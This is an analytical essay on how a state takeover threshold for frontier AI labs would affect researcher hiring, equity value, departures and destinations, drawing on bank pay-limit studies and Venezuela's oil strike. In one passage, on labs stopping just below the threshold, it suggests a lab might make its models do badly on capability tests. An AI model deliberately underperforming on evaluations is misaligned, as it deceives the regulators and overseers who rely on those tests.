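There is good evidence that job seekers avoid employers in financial trouble. In *Boarding a Sinking Ship*, Brown and Matsa (2016) used data from an online job platform to study applications to major financial firms during the Great Recession. As an employer's distress increased, fewer people applied, and the applicants were of lower quality. The effect was especially clear for jobs that required a college degree, and where the social safety net gave workers little protection against unemployment. Surveyed job seekers also had a fairly accurate idea of which firms were in trouble.

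If poor unemployment protection makes the effect stronger, many applicants were probably afraid of losing the new job. Candidates for an AI lab would have much less reason to fear this, since most could quickly find another. A lab near a capability threshold would also usually be rich enough to raise its offers, which a struggling bank could not easily do. Both differences suggest that a threshold would reduce applications by less than financial distress did. However, the reduction could be larger because nearly all of a lab's research jobs are of the kind for which the effect was clearest, and because a published threshold is easier to notice than a weak balance sheet.

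The pandemic offers a second test, with start-ups as the risky employers. *Flight to Safety* (Bernstein, Townsend and Xu, 2024) followed job seekers on AngelList Talent, a recruitment site for start-ups. When COVID-19 struck, people moved their searches and applications from less-established start-ups to more-established ones. The same individuals changed their behavior, so a change in who was looking for work can't fully explain the shift. The less-established companies received fewer and weaker applications, and their hiring eventually suffered.

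The pandemic made small, young companies look risky. A capability threshold would instead threaten the leading labs first, and a small start-up would still be years from reaching it. An applicant looking for safety might then prefer the start-up, though it could still go bankrupt for the usual reasons.

A fall in applications doesn't always mean worse hires. The Swedish companies heading for bankruptcy kept hiring able workers at about their usual rate, even as their best people left. A lab that gets a hundred good applications for each job can lose half of them and still make a good hire. The damage would be greater in specialties where only a few dozen people in the world are qualified.

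### Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up in San Francisco, has been offering risky equity to compete for researchers, though the risk is commercial. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched it in early 2025 with a founding team of 42. That July it raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion.

Meta began hiring Thinking Machines Lab's founding team after Mira Murati rejected a reported $1 billion offer for the company, according to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025. The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch* notes that his package was reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, a figure Meta called "ridiculous". In January 2026 five more people left within a week, four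 of them for OpenAI. By May, 13 of the lab's original 42 people had left, including three of the six co-founders, according to Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026). Seven had joined Meta, five OpenAI and one xAI.

That is a loss of about 26% a year. SignalFire's figures imply about 20% a year at Meta, the highest rate among the four large labs. The gap is suggestive at best because it rests on 42 people.

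Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, offer risky equity as one explanation. Candidates may see a young lab's options as riskier than stock in Google or Meta, which have given researchers large awards that they can turn into cash within months. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in January, but both had talked about listing within a year or two. Anthropic has since listed, and in October OpenAI was planning to list in 2027, according to Newcomer's *Anthropic's IPO Can't Wait Forever*.

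But the departures don't clearly show that staff discounted the equity. Many of those who left in 2026 did so as they passed their one-year cliff, and people who thought their options were worthless would have had no reason to wait for it. Some rivals were also offering founding staff more than $100 million over several years, which a founding engineer might well accept even if she considered her shares perfectly safe. If she had a grant of 0.1% of the company, worth $12 million at the July 2025 valuation, she would keep $3 million by leaving at the cliff and forfeit $9 million.

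The behavior of ordinary staff is better evidence, and it suggests that they value their equity highly. Sam Agre, a recruiter, told Business Insider that rank-and-file employees at Thinking Machines were so hard to poach that he had resorted to heading his messages with an offer of "$1.5 million" or more in cash. The company advertises salaries of $350,000 to $475,000 for software engineers. If many of them ignore offers of three times their salary, they must either think their shares are worth a lot or have other strong reasons to stay.

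Besides money, Kahn and Goldman mention limited computing power and frustration over the company's product plans as causes of the departures. Murati said she had fired Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, who was among those who left in January. Lilian Weng, another co-founder, returned to OpenAI in July after months of severe illness, according to Ramesh (2026), in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*.

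The company still kept recruiting. It had more than 150 employees by May 2026 and had hired Soumith Chintala, the creator of the widely used AI software PyTorch, from Meta as its technology chief. Carina Hong, who runs the start-up Axiom Math, told Business Insider that no company tried harder to poach her researchers.

Investors grew alarmed in January, when a planned funding round at a $50 billion valuation seemed to be in danger, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reported that in September Thinking Machines was negotiating for $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion, with about half the money coming from Nvidia. By November 9 a $5 billion round at a $40 billion valuation was close to completion, according to *Инвесторы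 удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), a Russian report that cites Business Insider. At that valuation, the hypothetical engineer who left at her cliff would have given up about $30 million, before dilution and the cost of exercising her options.

That possibility of a large gain probably helps Thinking Machines recruit, and a frontier lab would lose it under a capability threshold with poor compensation. The lab would still have the computing power and finished products that young companies lack. But OpenAI and Anthropic have attracted some people partly because their equity looked safer, and under a threshold it might no longer look safe.

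### Senior researchers, new graduates and foreign nationals

Senior researchers would probably be the first to turn a threatened lab down, because they have the most offers to choose from. During the pandemic, experienced and highly qualified applicants moved away from early-stage companies more than others did, according to NBER's *The COVID-19 Pandemic and Labor Supply to Startups* (2021). But many senior researchers are already rich, and one with $20 million in savings would need only a modestly larger grant to accept even a random takeover risk. Labs negotiate with them individually and can tailor the terms, so they could still hire many of them by paying more.

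New graduates have fewer alternatives and less money to fall back on, so a takeover that wiped out their grants would hurt them more. But they would keep the training, contacts and name on their résumé, which are much of what a first job at a frontier lab gives them. If less experienced applicants react as mildly as they did in the pandemic, a lab could keep filling its junior posts, though it would have fewer people to teach the new hires.

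State control could bring citizenship or clearance rules that shut foreign nationals out of the most advanced research, and those employees could lose both their jobs and their unvested units. Suppose the law lets everyone's units keep vesting as long as they stay employed, but a foreign researcher has a 50% chance of losing her job after a takeover. If the risk of a takeover is 10% a year, a $2 million grant is worth about $1.77 million to her and the full $2 million to an American colleague, a difference the share price would not reflect.

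A foreign researcher may also need the job to stay in the country. People on an H-1B, a common American work visa, usually have at most 60 days after their employment ends to find another sponsor or change their status. A larger equity grant would do little to reduce that risk, so some foreign researchers might refuse an offer that an American with the same skills and savings would accept.

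## How much does money matter to these researchers?

So far, the engineer has acted as if she cared only about money. jhallard, who worked at a frontier lab, doubts that real researchers are like this. According to jhallard, the most important people at the frontier have the best outside offers and are often already rich, so they care more about the mission, prestige and interesting problems than about another million dollars.

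Equity can affect departures even among people who didn't choose their careers for money. If the engineer cared only about money, she would take a rival's expiring offer once the yearly risk of a takeover passed about 13%. If she also liked her project and colleagues enough to want an extra $300,000 to give them up, she would stay until the risk reached about 52%, provided she expected to like the work just as much under the state. If she expected a takeover to spoil the work as well as cancel her unvested units, she would leave at about 39%.

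### Choices that money explains badly

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shares to give, but it still hired leading researchers. According to its tax filing for 2016, it paid Ilya Sutskever, its research director, more than $1.9 million that year. The hiring shows that top researchers would join without equity, but only for a while. In 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in which employees could hold stakes.

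Several former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly and couldn't be trusted with the technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The founders have become enormously rich, but they could hardly have counted on that. Even people who joined in 2024 had little reason to expect a fortune, since Anthropic's sales had been only about $41 million the year before (Weinberg, *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*). Weinberg estimates that options on $1 million of stock awarded in 2024 had become about $66 million of stock by the listing.

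The refusals of Meta's offers in 2025 don't clearly show that researchers put principle above money. In July 2025, Wired reported that Meta had approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines Lab and that none had accepted. But they already held founding equity in a company whose valuation later more than tripled, so refusing may have been a good financial bet as well as a matter of principle. Several of the founding staff later joined Meta.

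Jacob Coxon gave up equity more clearly. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, after four months there. He said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that staff had to stay six months before any stock vested. On a typical four-year schedule, an eighth of his grant would have vested two months later, which would be $250,000 for a $2 million grant. Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he could perhaps afford the loss more easily than most new hires. Other researchers who had resigned over safety had worked for years and presumably vested much of their stock.

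Leading researchers also say that they want computing power, influence over what their lab builds and freedom to pursue their own technical ideas, according to Axios. Meta paid heavily for several researchers who soon left. But an individual move can rarely be traced to a single motive. In 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and John Jumper left it for Anthropic. Both companies were expected to list on the stock market. Google has plenty of computing power, so the desire for more is unlikely to explain these moves alone.

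### Evidence that equity still matters

The strongest evidence that equity matters to these researchers is the timing of resignations, since someone who cared only about purpose would have no reason to wait for equity to vest. At ordinary companies, people put off quitting until their options vest, and several of Thinking Machines' founding staff left as they passed their one-year vesting cliff.

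The labs' heavy spending on stock awards fits this, since managers presumably think the awards help keep people. They could be overpaying staff who would have stayed anyway, but they see individual negotiations and resignations that outsiders don't.

Large unvested holdings don't keep everyone. TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮* reports that Anthropic lost three leading members of the team behind Claude Code, its programming tool, within two weeks shortly before its listing, and that the product head, Cat Wu, joined OpenAI. Those who left would have forfeited their unvested shares unless they had special terms. OpenAI may have compensated Wu for the loss.

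Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an August article about Anthropic's job interviews, reports that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining the company for the right reasons. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, which for shareholders would be close to a takeover without compensation.

The question may help Anthropic select people who would tolerate such a loss, but the answers are poor evidence of what candidates would do. Some candidates for AI jobs pay thousands of dollars for coaching, and most could guess which answer the interviewer wants. One person wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had admitted they would be unhappy and that the interviewer didn't seem to like it. Anthropic also refuses to negotiate its offers, which may put off some of the people who care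 most about pay.

The choices Anthropic's founders made in 2021 are a poor guide to how most of today's staff would behave, because the median employee has been there for only about nine months. That figure is an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026).

### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Altman. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned within days.

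The employees had a great deal of money at stake in a tender offer, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and was due to close in early December. The buyers had not yet sent the money, and Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive was still pressing ahead, assuming Altman would return. Staff who wanted to sell their shares therefore had a strong reason to sign the petition. Fortune's reporter also understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft it.

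People who cared about the company's purpose or its leader also had a reason to sign. The signers said they could not work with people who "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees" (Vance, Ludlow and Savov, *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft*). Sutskever signed even though he had helped to remove Altman. Once most of their colleagues had signed, the rest would have found it awkward to refuse.

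The tender offer alone can't explain so many signatures. Only 23 people did not sign, so if 100 employees had joined too recently to sell any shares, at least 77 of them signed anyway. But they had unvested equity that would also have lost value if OpenAI collapsed. To separate financial motives from support for the chief executive, we would need a case in which staff would have lost their share sale by bringing him back.

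The letter is also weak evidence that people would have left. Signing carried little risk, since Microsoft had offered jobs to the whole team and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, was also trying to recruit them (Jones, 2023, *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*). Staff did not want to join Microsoft, which they saw as bureaucratic, and worried about the money they would lose by moving. They used the letter as a bargaining chip, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which cites Business Insider.

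A state takeover could unite staff in the same way. If the state dismissed a popular chief executive, canceled unvested equity and turned the lab to military work, people with different motives would have reason to threaten to leave together. If it kept the managers and paid for unvested awards, it would mostly face objections from staff who opposed public control or the work itself.

### What happens when staff become rich

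A listing or tender offer lets employees turn shares into savings, which makes it easier for them to resign on principle and harder for the lab to retain them with more equity. Suppose the engineer has $1 million in savings, her colleague has $20 million, and each would forfeit $900,000 by leaving. The loss matters far less to the colleague. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person whose wealth has doubled, the colleague would have to stand to lose about $18 million to have the same financial reason to stay as the engineer. Under the more cautious assumption used for the earlier valuations, where the extra dollar is worth a quarter as much, no grant would be large enough.

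Extra money may matter more to rich researchers who plan to donate it than to those who want it for themselves. Many of Anthropic's early employees came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Someone who plans to give her shares away may value the fiftieth million dollars almost as much as the first, because it could pay for nearly as much good work. Anthropic's matching of staff donations could further increase what her chosen charity receives from her next shares. A rich donor might therefore respond to a retention grant much as an investor would, and a takeover that canceled her unvested units would also eliminate the donations she had planned to fund with them.

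A tender offer can give people some independence while leaving them with a lot to lose. Under the limits of Anthropic's 2025 buyback, someone who sold the maximum of $2 million must have held at least $10 million in shares, and so kept at least $8 million. Whether those shares kept her at the company depended on how many had yet to vest.

Most of the evidence on how wealth affects quitting comes from other workers. Inventors became more likely to leave after their companies went public, and executives after their options vested early, but both groups had other reasons to go. The Week's *Anthropic* relays an observer's impression that there was little euphoria at the company after its listing and that staff were more worried about AI than about money. People who have just become millionaires have less reason to worry about money, so their mood doesn't show how they would have felt without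 the wealth.

### How staff might see public control

During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, employees at other labs objected to particular military uses of AI more than to government control. Nearly 50 OpenAI employees and 175 at Google published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, and more than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, according to The Decoder. Both groups wanted their employers to refuse to let the military use their models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight.

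The open letter soon had more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and about half the signers gave their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. At that point, the OpenAI signers were little more than 1% of the company's staff. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at nearly a thousand. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reported that unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft made a similar demand.

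Far fewer people are known to have resigned than to have signed a letter. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI lost at least one person over the controversy, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work. But the signers were asking their companies to say no, and after a takeover there might be no independent company left to ask. Some people who had been content to sign might then decide to leave.

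Other staff want the government to do more. In July 2026 more than 1,200 lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking Washington to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. About 530 of them, including Amodei, worked at Anthropic and made up roughly a tenth of its staff. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed. The signers did not ask for state ownership, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

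The signers worried that no company could safely slow down alone. A state could solve that problem by taking over every leading lab at the same threshold, and some signers might welcome that. Taking over one lab while the others kept racing would not solve it. The two letters are also compatible, since an employee can want the government to restrain AI development and still refuse to build surveillance tools for the government.

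Political donations suggest the same thing and, unlike signatures, cost money. Mission Local reported that employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to support Scott Wiener, a congressional candidate who had written a bill to regulate AI labs. OpenAI's leaders had opposed the bill. But employees who support regulating private labs may not support nationalizing them, and donors may be unusually political.

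No published survey measures how many lab employees would stay under state control. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, has been running an anonymous survey with Coventry University at six companies, but it covers how staff raise concerns, not ownership or pay. The survey's page gives no results, sample size or response rate. Anyone at the six companies can take part, so people with concerns may be overrepresented. In an earlier AIWI survey, most lab insiders did not know whether their company had a whistleblowing policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*.

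### Which employees care most about equity

Equity probably matters most to recent hires, who have the most left to vest and often the least savings. Early staff can more easily act on their views, though those views differ. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist, argues that technical staff may sacrifice more for their values than executives would. The essay also notes that when people resign because they can't change a lab's direction, others take their place, often with similar ideas.

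These groups overlap. A safety researcher hired last month, for example, may have strong convictions and no savings. The evidence doesn't show whether her convictions or her need for money would matter more when she decided whether to stay.

| Employees | What probably matters most | How firm the evidence is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recent hires with modest savings | Pay and unvested equity | Fairly firm that equity affects when people leave, from studies of other companies; the size of the effect at AI labs is unknown |
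| Early staff who are already rich | Purpose, colleagues and control over their work; also equity, if they plan to give it away | Moderate; mostly inference from their wealth and a few careers |
| Leading model builders | Computing power and influence, alongside competitive pay | Weak; interviews and individual moves |
| Safety researchers | Purpose, including how the state would use the models | Weak; a few resignations and letters from people who chose to sign |

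## Where would the people who leave go?

Most of the researchers and engineers who leave Google DeepMind join another frontier lab. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to figures from the British company Zeki Data reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). If a takeover law named only DeepMind, those three companies would be the obvious places to go. If it covered every developer that reached a certain level of capability, equity in those companies would be at risk too, and people leaving would have more reason to look elsewhere.

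### Who is moving now

Zeki used public information to track 20,900 research scientists, machine-learning engineers and similar staff at ten companies, excluding managers, executives and interns. At DeepMind, the number of people who joined for each one who left fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only part of the quarter. The report's 2025 figures for other labs were 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta.

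These ratios depend heavily on how fast a lab grows. A lab that loses 10% of its staff a year hires two people for each one who leaves if it grows by 10%, and eleven if it doubles in size. Since 2022, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 27% at DeepMind, so growth accounts for much of the gap between their ratios.

Moves between two labs are better evidence of what people prefer. SignalFire found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). For DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. But a fast-growing lab has more openings, so growth probably inflates these numbers as well.

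Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that DeepMind's losses coincided with tighter rules on publishing research, including a six-month delay for some papers. A lab under state control would probably publish even less, so some of its researchers might leave for employers that let them publish, whatever happened to their equity.

### The main destinations

The table gives a rough judgment of how each destination would look to someone leaving a lab that was close to the threshold.

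| Destination | Would the threshold cover it? | Computing power | Equity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier rival in the same country | Not if the law names other companies; otherwise yes, once it is capable enough | Plenty | Large grants, at growing risk under a universal rule |
| New start-up | Probably not for years | Whatever investors will pay for | Founding shares, which could become worthless |
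| Large technology firm | Perhaps its AI unit | Often plenty, though teams compete for it | Listed shares that depend mostly on other businesses |
| Maker of open-weight models | The same as any other developer | Varies widely | Usually start-up shares |
| Lab abroad | No, but its own government might set a threshold | Varies; may depend on imported chips | Varies |
| Work outside AI | No | Little needed | From none to large |

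Start-ups can now raise enough money to attract very senior people. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round at a valuation of $5.1 billion, so a researcher with 0.5% of it would have a stake worth $25.5 million on paper. In August 2026 Jeff Dean and three well-known colleagues left Google to start Discovery Loop.

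The leading labs have promised to buy computing power worth billions or tens of billions of dollars, according to jhallard. A start-up like Silver's can test new ideas with $1.1 billion, but it would need far more to train a model on the scale of the largest ones. Researchers who specialize in huge training runs would therefore be less useful there than those who invent new methods.

A large technology firm can afford computing power but may not give it to the researcher who wants it. Shortly before Noam Shazeer announced that he was leaving Google for OpenAI, Google moved computing power from one of his projects to a team in London, according to Love, Mascarenhas and Metz in *Google poised to lose two more senior AI researchers to Anthropic*.

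Hiring stars also doesn't guarantee that a company will catch up. jhallard points out that Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind at enormous cost and, by early 2026, still hadn't rejoined the top American labs. jhallard argues this is because results depend on particular combinations of researchers and managers, and on unwritten knowledge. If so, a threshold that scattered a team across six employers would destroy some of the team's value, while a rival that hired the whole team might get most of it.

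Researchers who object to state control might be drawn to makers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The state could take over such a company after it crossed the threshold, but it couldn't take back the copies already downloaded. The company's equity is harder to judge, because competitors can also run its models and undercut its prices.

Labs outside the United States already compete for the same people. Nolan reported that DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires that Zeki tracked in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but 18.6% in 2025–26. Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI gained the most. In Asia, ByteDance of China, Sakana AI of Japan and Sarvam AI of India are gaining ground. An American threshold would not apply to a foreign company, but a researcher who moved abroad to escape a government takeover might find that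 the government there had similar plans.

Some people would leave AI, especially those with enough savings to retire and those who object to every remaining lab. Others could go to trading firms, which need similar mathematical skills and can pay in cash. Zeki's published breakdown doesn't show how many people who left DeepMind took either route.

### Naming companies or setting a capability level

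Suppose a rival offers the engineer a $2 million equity grant that vests in four equal parts, one at the end of each year. Her present lab has a 20% yearly risk of a takeover, and a takeover of any lab cancels that lab's unvested equity. If share prices stay flat and she sells each part when it vests, the grant is worth the following amounts under different laws.

| Law | Takeover risk at the rival in years 1 to 4 | Average value of the grant |
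| --- | --- | --- |
| Names only her present lab | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | $2.00m |
| Covers any developer at a set level; the rival is two years behind | 0%, 0%, 20%, 40% | $1.64m |
| The same law, but new hires help the rival catch up a year sooner | 0%, 20%, 40%, 40% | $1.28m |
| Takes over all leading labs when one crosses | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | $1.18m |

If a takeover law names only certain labs, employees at those labs have an extra reason to join any rival it leaves out. That reason is weaker if the law covers all developers, and it weakens further as more good people move, because they bring the rival closer to the threshold for a takeover. If the state took over every leading lab as soon as one crossed the threshold, moving between them wouldn't protect an employee's equity.

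Assuming a flat share price makes the universal rule look harsher than it might be. A rival that caught up a year early would probably be worth much more, and an employee who moved there might gain more from its growth than she lost to the higher risk. She would also be vesting her grant during that time. For someone who planned to stay only two years, a lab two years behind the threshold would be as safe as one the law didn't cover.

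A universal rule also gives a lab a reason to stop just below the threshold. In the earlier example with three outcomes, a breakthrough multiplied a lab's value by five. If the lab could stop short and still be worth three times its present value, its shareholders, including employees with shares, would gain from stopping whenever they expected the state to pay less than that. But employees who had joined to build the most capable models might leave for a lab, perhaps abroad, that intended to keep going.

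Something similar happened in the American bank rescue that began in 2008. The Treasury could appoint directors to a rescued bank once it missed six dividend payments to the government. *The Carrot and the Stick*, a study of the program, found a sharp break in the distribution of missed payments at five. Banks apparently avoided missing a sixth to keep the Treasury from appointing directors.

Unlike a bank, which can count its missed payments, a lab often doesn't know how capable a model will be until it has trained it. A lab could easily stop just short of the threshold if the law measured computing power, but that would be much harder if the law measured capability. In that case, the lab might leave a wide margin or make its models do badly on the tests. If the state set the threshold to discourage dangerous development rather than to acquire the labs, it might welcome the wide margin.

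### What bankers did under pay limits

Limits on bankers' pay offer some evidence about how far people will move to escape a rule. The comparison is imperfect because the limits reduced or reshaped pay without taking anyone's shares, but it shows what happens when a rule covers only some employers.

The clearest case is star analysts at investment banks, who research companies' shares. In the early 2000s, American regulators barred banks from linking analysts' pay to investment banking revenue. At one big bank, the median analyst's bonus fell from about $940,000 in 2001 to $450,000 in 2005, adjusted for inflation. In a study summarized by the Cato Institute, Guan, Li and colleagues found that the proportion of investment banks' star analysts who left rose from 5.1% to 11.8%.

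Most of those who left still went elsewhere, but the share going to hedge funds, private equity or venture capital rose from 24.1% before the reforms to 31.1% after them. Because departures also rose, the share of all star analysts at these banks who made such a move roughly tripled, from 1.2% to 3.7%. The researchers found no rise in departures among star analysts at firms with little or no investment banking business, which had less to lose from the rules. That makes it more likely that the pay cuts caused the departures.

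A Chinese policy that limited executives' pay at only some companies had a similar effect. According to *Executive Compensation Limits and Executive Turnover* (2023), voluntary departures rose, and the executives who left increasingly joined companies the policy didn't cover. They had also delivered better results than other executives in the year before they left.

The European Union's bonus cap, passed in 2013, had a much weaker effect. It limited bonuses to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% with shareholders' approval. *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2018) followed executives at 45 large banks in 14 countries. Those whose contracts exceeded the cap were not significantly more likely to resign afterwards than those whose contracts already complied. Turnover rose among chief executives of poorly performing banks, but the researchers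 think those banks were pushing them out.

The European rules may have caused less movement than the Chinese ones because they covered a whole industry rather than a few companies, or because they left the banks free to raise fixed pay. The banks raised it enough to keep executives' expected total pay about the same, which the Chinese companies weren't free to do. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a universal takeover threshold would keep people where they were.

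American banks that accepted rescue money also faced pay limits. The Washington Times (2009) reported that two large banks told the program's inspector general they had lost staff to competitors not subject to the limits, and one blamed the limits for losing five executives. A study that Hayward (2012) describes found higher executive turnover at banks that took the money than at those that didn't. Of 263 banks approved for the program, 35 turned it down, and these tended to have higher-paid chief executives. Banks could avoid the limits by refusing the money, but a lab above a takeover threshold could not opt out.

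The strictest American pay limits drove out fewer executives than many people had predicted. In October 2009 Kenneth Feinberg, the Treasury official in charge of pay at the companies receiving the most government support, cut the total pay of their top 25 executives by about half on average. Early in 2010, 84% of the affected executives were still there (Allen 2010, *Despite Pay Limits, Executives Remain at Bailed-Out Firms*). Feinberg later cited the companies' retention of top employees as a success.

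Losing 16% in at most five months is still a pace of about a third a year. The 84% also excludes anyone who resigned before the cuts became official, and Outside the Beltway's *Top Employees Flee Pay-Limited Firms* quotes a press report that some top employees did. Some of those who stayed may have done so because few banks were hiring. An AI researcher with several offers would find it much easier to leave.

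### Venezuela's oil engineers

A strike at PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, gives a better idea of what happens when a large group of specialists has to find new employers. Staff walked out in late 2002 to protest President Hugo Chávez's efforts to control the company. In 2003 he fired more than 18,000 of them, almost half the workforce, and barred them from any company that did business with PDVSA, according to MasterMetals Blog's *Brain haemorrhage* (2014), a copy of an article from The Economist. Those fired included 75% of the engineers and 70% of the research scientists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Venezuela’s Oil Workers Moving On*.

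Only about 1,000 of the fired PDVSA workers, roughly one in twenty, had gone abroad by 2005. Lino Carrillo, a senior manager, spent two years looking for work in Caracas and used up his savings before the Canadian company Suncor hired him. Canada suited people like him because Alberta's oil sands contain heavy crude much like Venezuela's. The number of Venezuelans in Alberta rose from 465 in 2001 to 3,860 in 2011, although that count includes families and people who had never worked for PDVSA.

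Carrillo thinks Canada would have developed its oil sands anyway, but Venezuelans with 15 or 20 years of experience helped it do so faster, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Venezuelan expats who helped propel Canada oil sands growth see return home* (2026). Pedro Pereira, who had run PDVSA's research on heavy crude, set up a similar group at the University of Calgary and recruited dozens of fellow Venezuelans. A single well-known researcher who left an AI lab could attract former colleagues in the same way.

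Colombia probably gained the most. Hundreds of Venezuelans went there, and the country's oil output rose from 526,000 barrels a day in 2005 to nearly a million in 2011. Roughly half of that increase came from the Rubiales field. Former PDVSA executives bought the company that ran it when the field was producing barely 14,000 barrels a day, and by 2011 it was producing about 250,000, according to WRVO's *Venezuelan Know-How Fuels Rise Of Colombian Oil* (2011).

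Colombia's oil output grew partly because of the Venezuelans, but the country had also made its oil regions safer and offered investors better terms, and oil prices had risen sharply. Ronald Pantin, who led the purchase of the Rubiales field, had left PDVSA before the mass dismissals. Aray Casanova and Vera estimate in *A tale of oil production collapse* that Venezuela produced about a million barrels a day less on average after 1999 than it otherwise would have, but their estimate includes the effects of poor investment and mismanagement as well as the loss of staff.

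PDVSA was already state-owned, and most of these people were fired, so the case can't be used to predict how many researchers would resign over a takeover. It is more useful for understanding what happens after people leave. The engineers did their best work where they found suitable oil and somebody willing to invest, and AI researchers would similarly need computing power. Few of the engineers are likely to return, because by 2026 most of the experts in Canada were at least 55 and had built their lives there.

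### What could slow people down

California law does little to stop a researcher from joining a competitor. It voids almost any contract that stops someone from working in a lawful profession, trade or business. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court refused to make an exception for narrow restrictions, and since 2024 the ban has also applied to agreements that employees signed in other states. The law still allows employers to require loyalty from current employees.

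The main exception to California's ban on noncompete agreements is for people who sell a business. A founder who sold her entire stake to the state could make a binding promise not to compete with the lab. The exception probably wouldn't cover an engineer with a tiny fraction of the shares, because a California appeals court has refused to let an employer use a small shareholding to get around the ban.

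Outside California, many American states enforce non-compete agreements that they consider reasonable. English courts do too, which matters to DeepMind's staff in London. Fortune reported in 2025 that labs were using strict non-competes to keep researchers. Congress could also override California's ban in a takeover law, since federal law prevails over state law.

Forbidding someone to work for a rival is much easier than forcing her to stay. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a law that in effect made it a crime to quit a job after taking an advance on wages. American courts also don't order employees to carry out contracts for personal work. An employee who left before the end of a fixed term might at most owe damages, and most lab employees have no fixed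 term. The Supreme Court has upheld military conscription as an exception, but a takeover law would not by itself conscript researchers.

Trade-secret law restricts what people take with them. An engineer can use her general skills at a rival but not her former lab's confidential training methods, though the two are often hard to tell apart. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can't bar her from a job merely because of what she knows, but her new employer can still face a lawsuit. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, for allegedly extracting confidential information from job candidates, according to Axios. If a state classified a lab's methods after a takeover, a researcher who revealed them could face prison, so leaving beforehand might be safer.

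Foreign nationals face more obstacles. An H-1B worker can usually start at another American employer once that employer has filed a petition, while someone with an O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability, generally has to wait for approval. Starting a company is harder, because the new company must be able to sponsor its own founder. jhallard suggests that a government could steer people toward favored labs by speeding up visa renewals there or by exempting those labs from security clearance rules.

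Export controls could make moving abroad harder. American rules can treat sharing controlled technical information with a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. If the government controlled advanced training methods, an American might need a license to use them at a lab in Paris or Singapore. The same rule would hamper American labs with many foreign researchers. Published research generally falls outside these controls, so they would do less to slow its spread.

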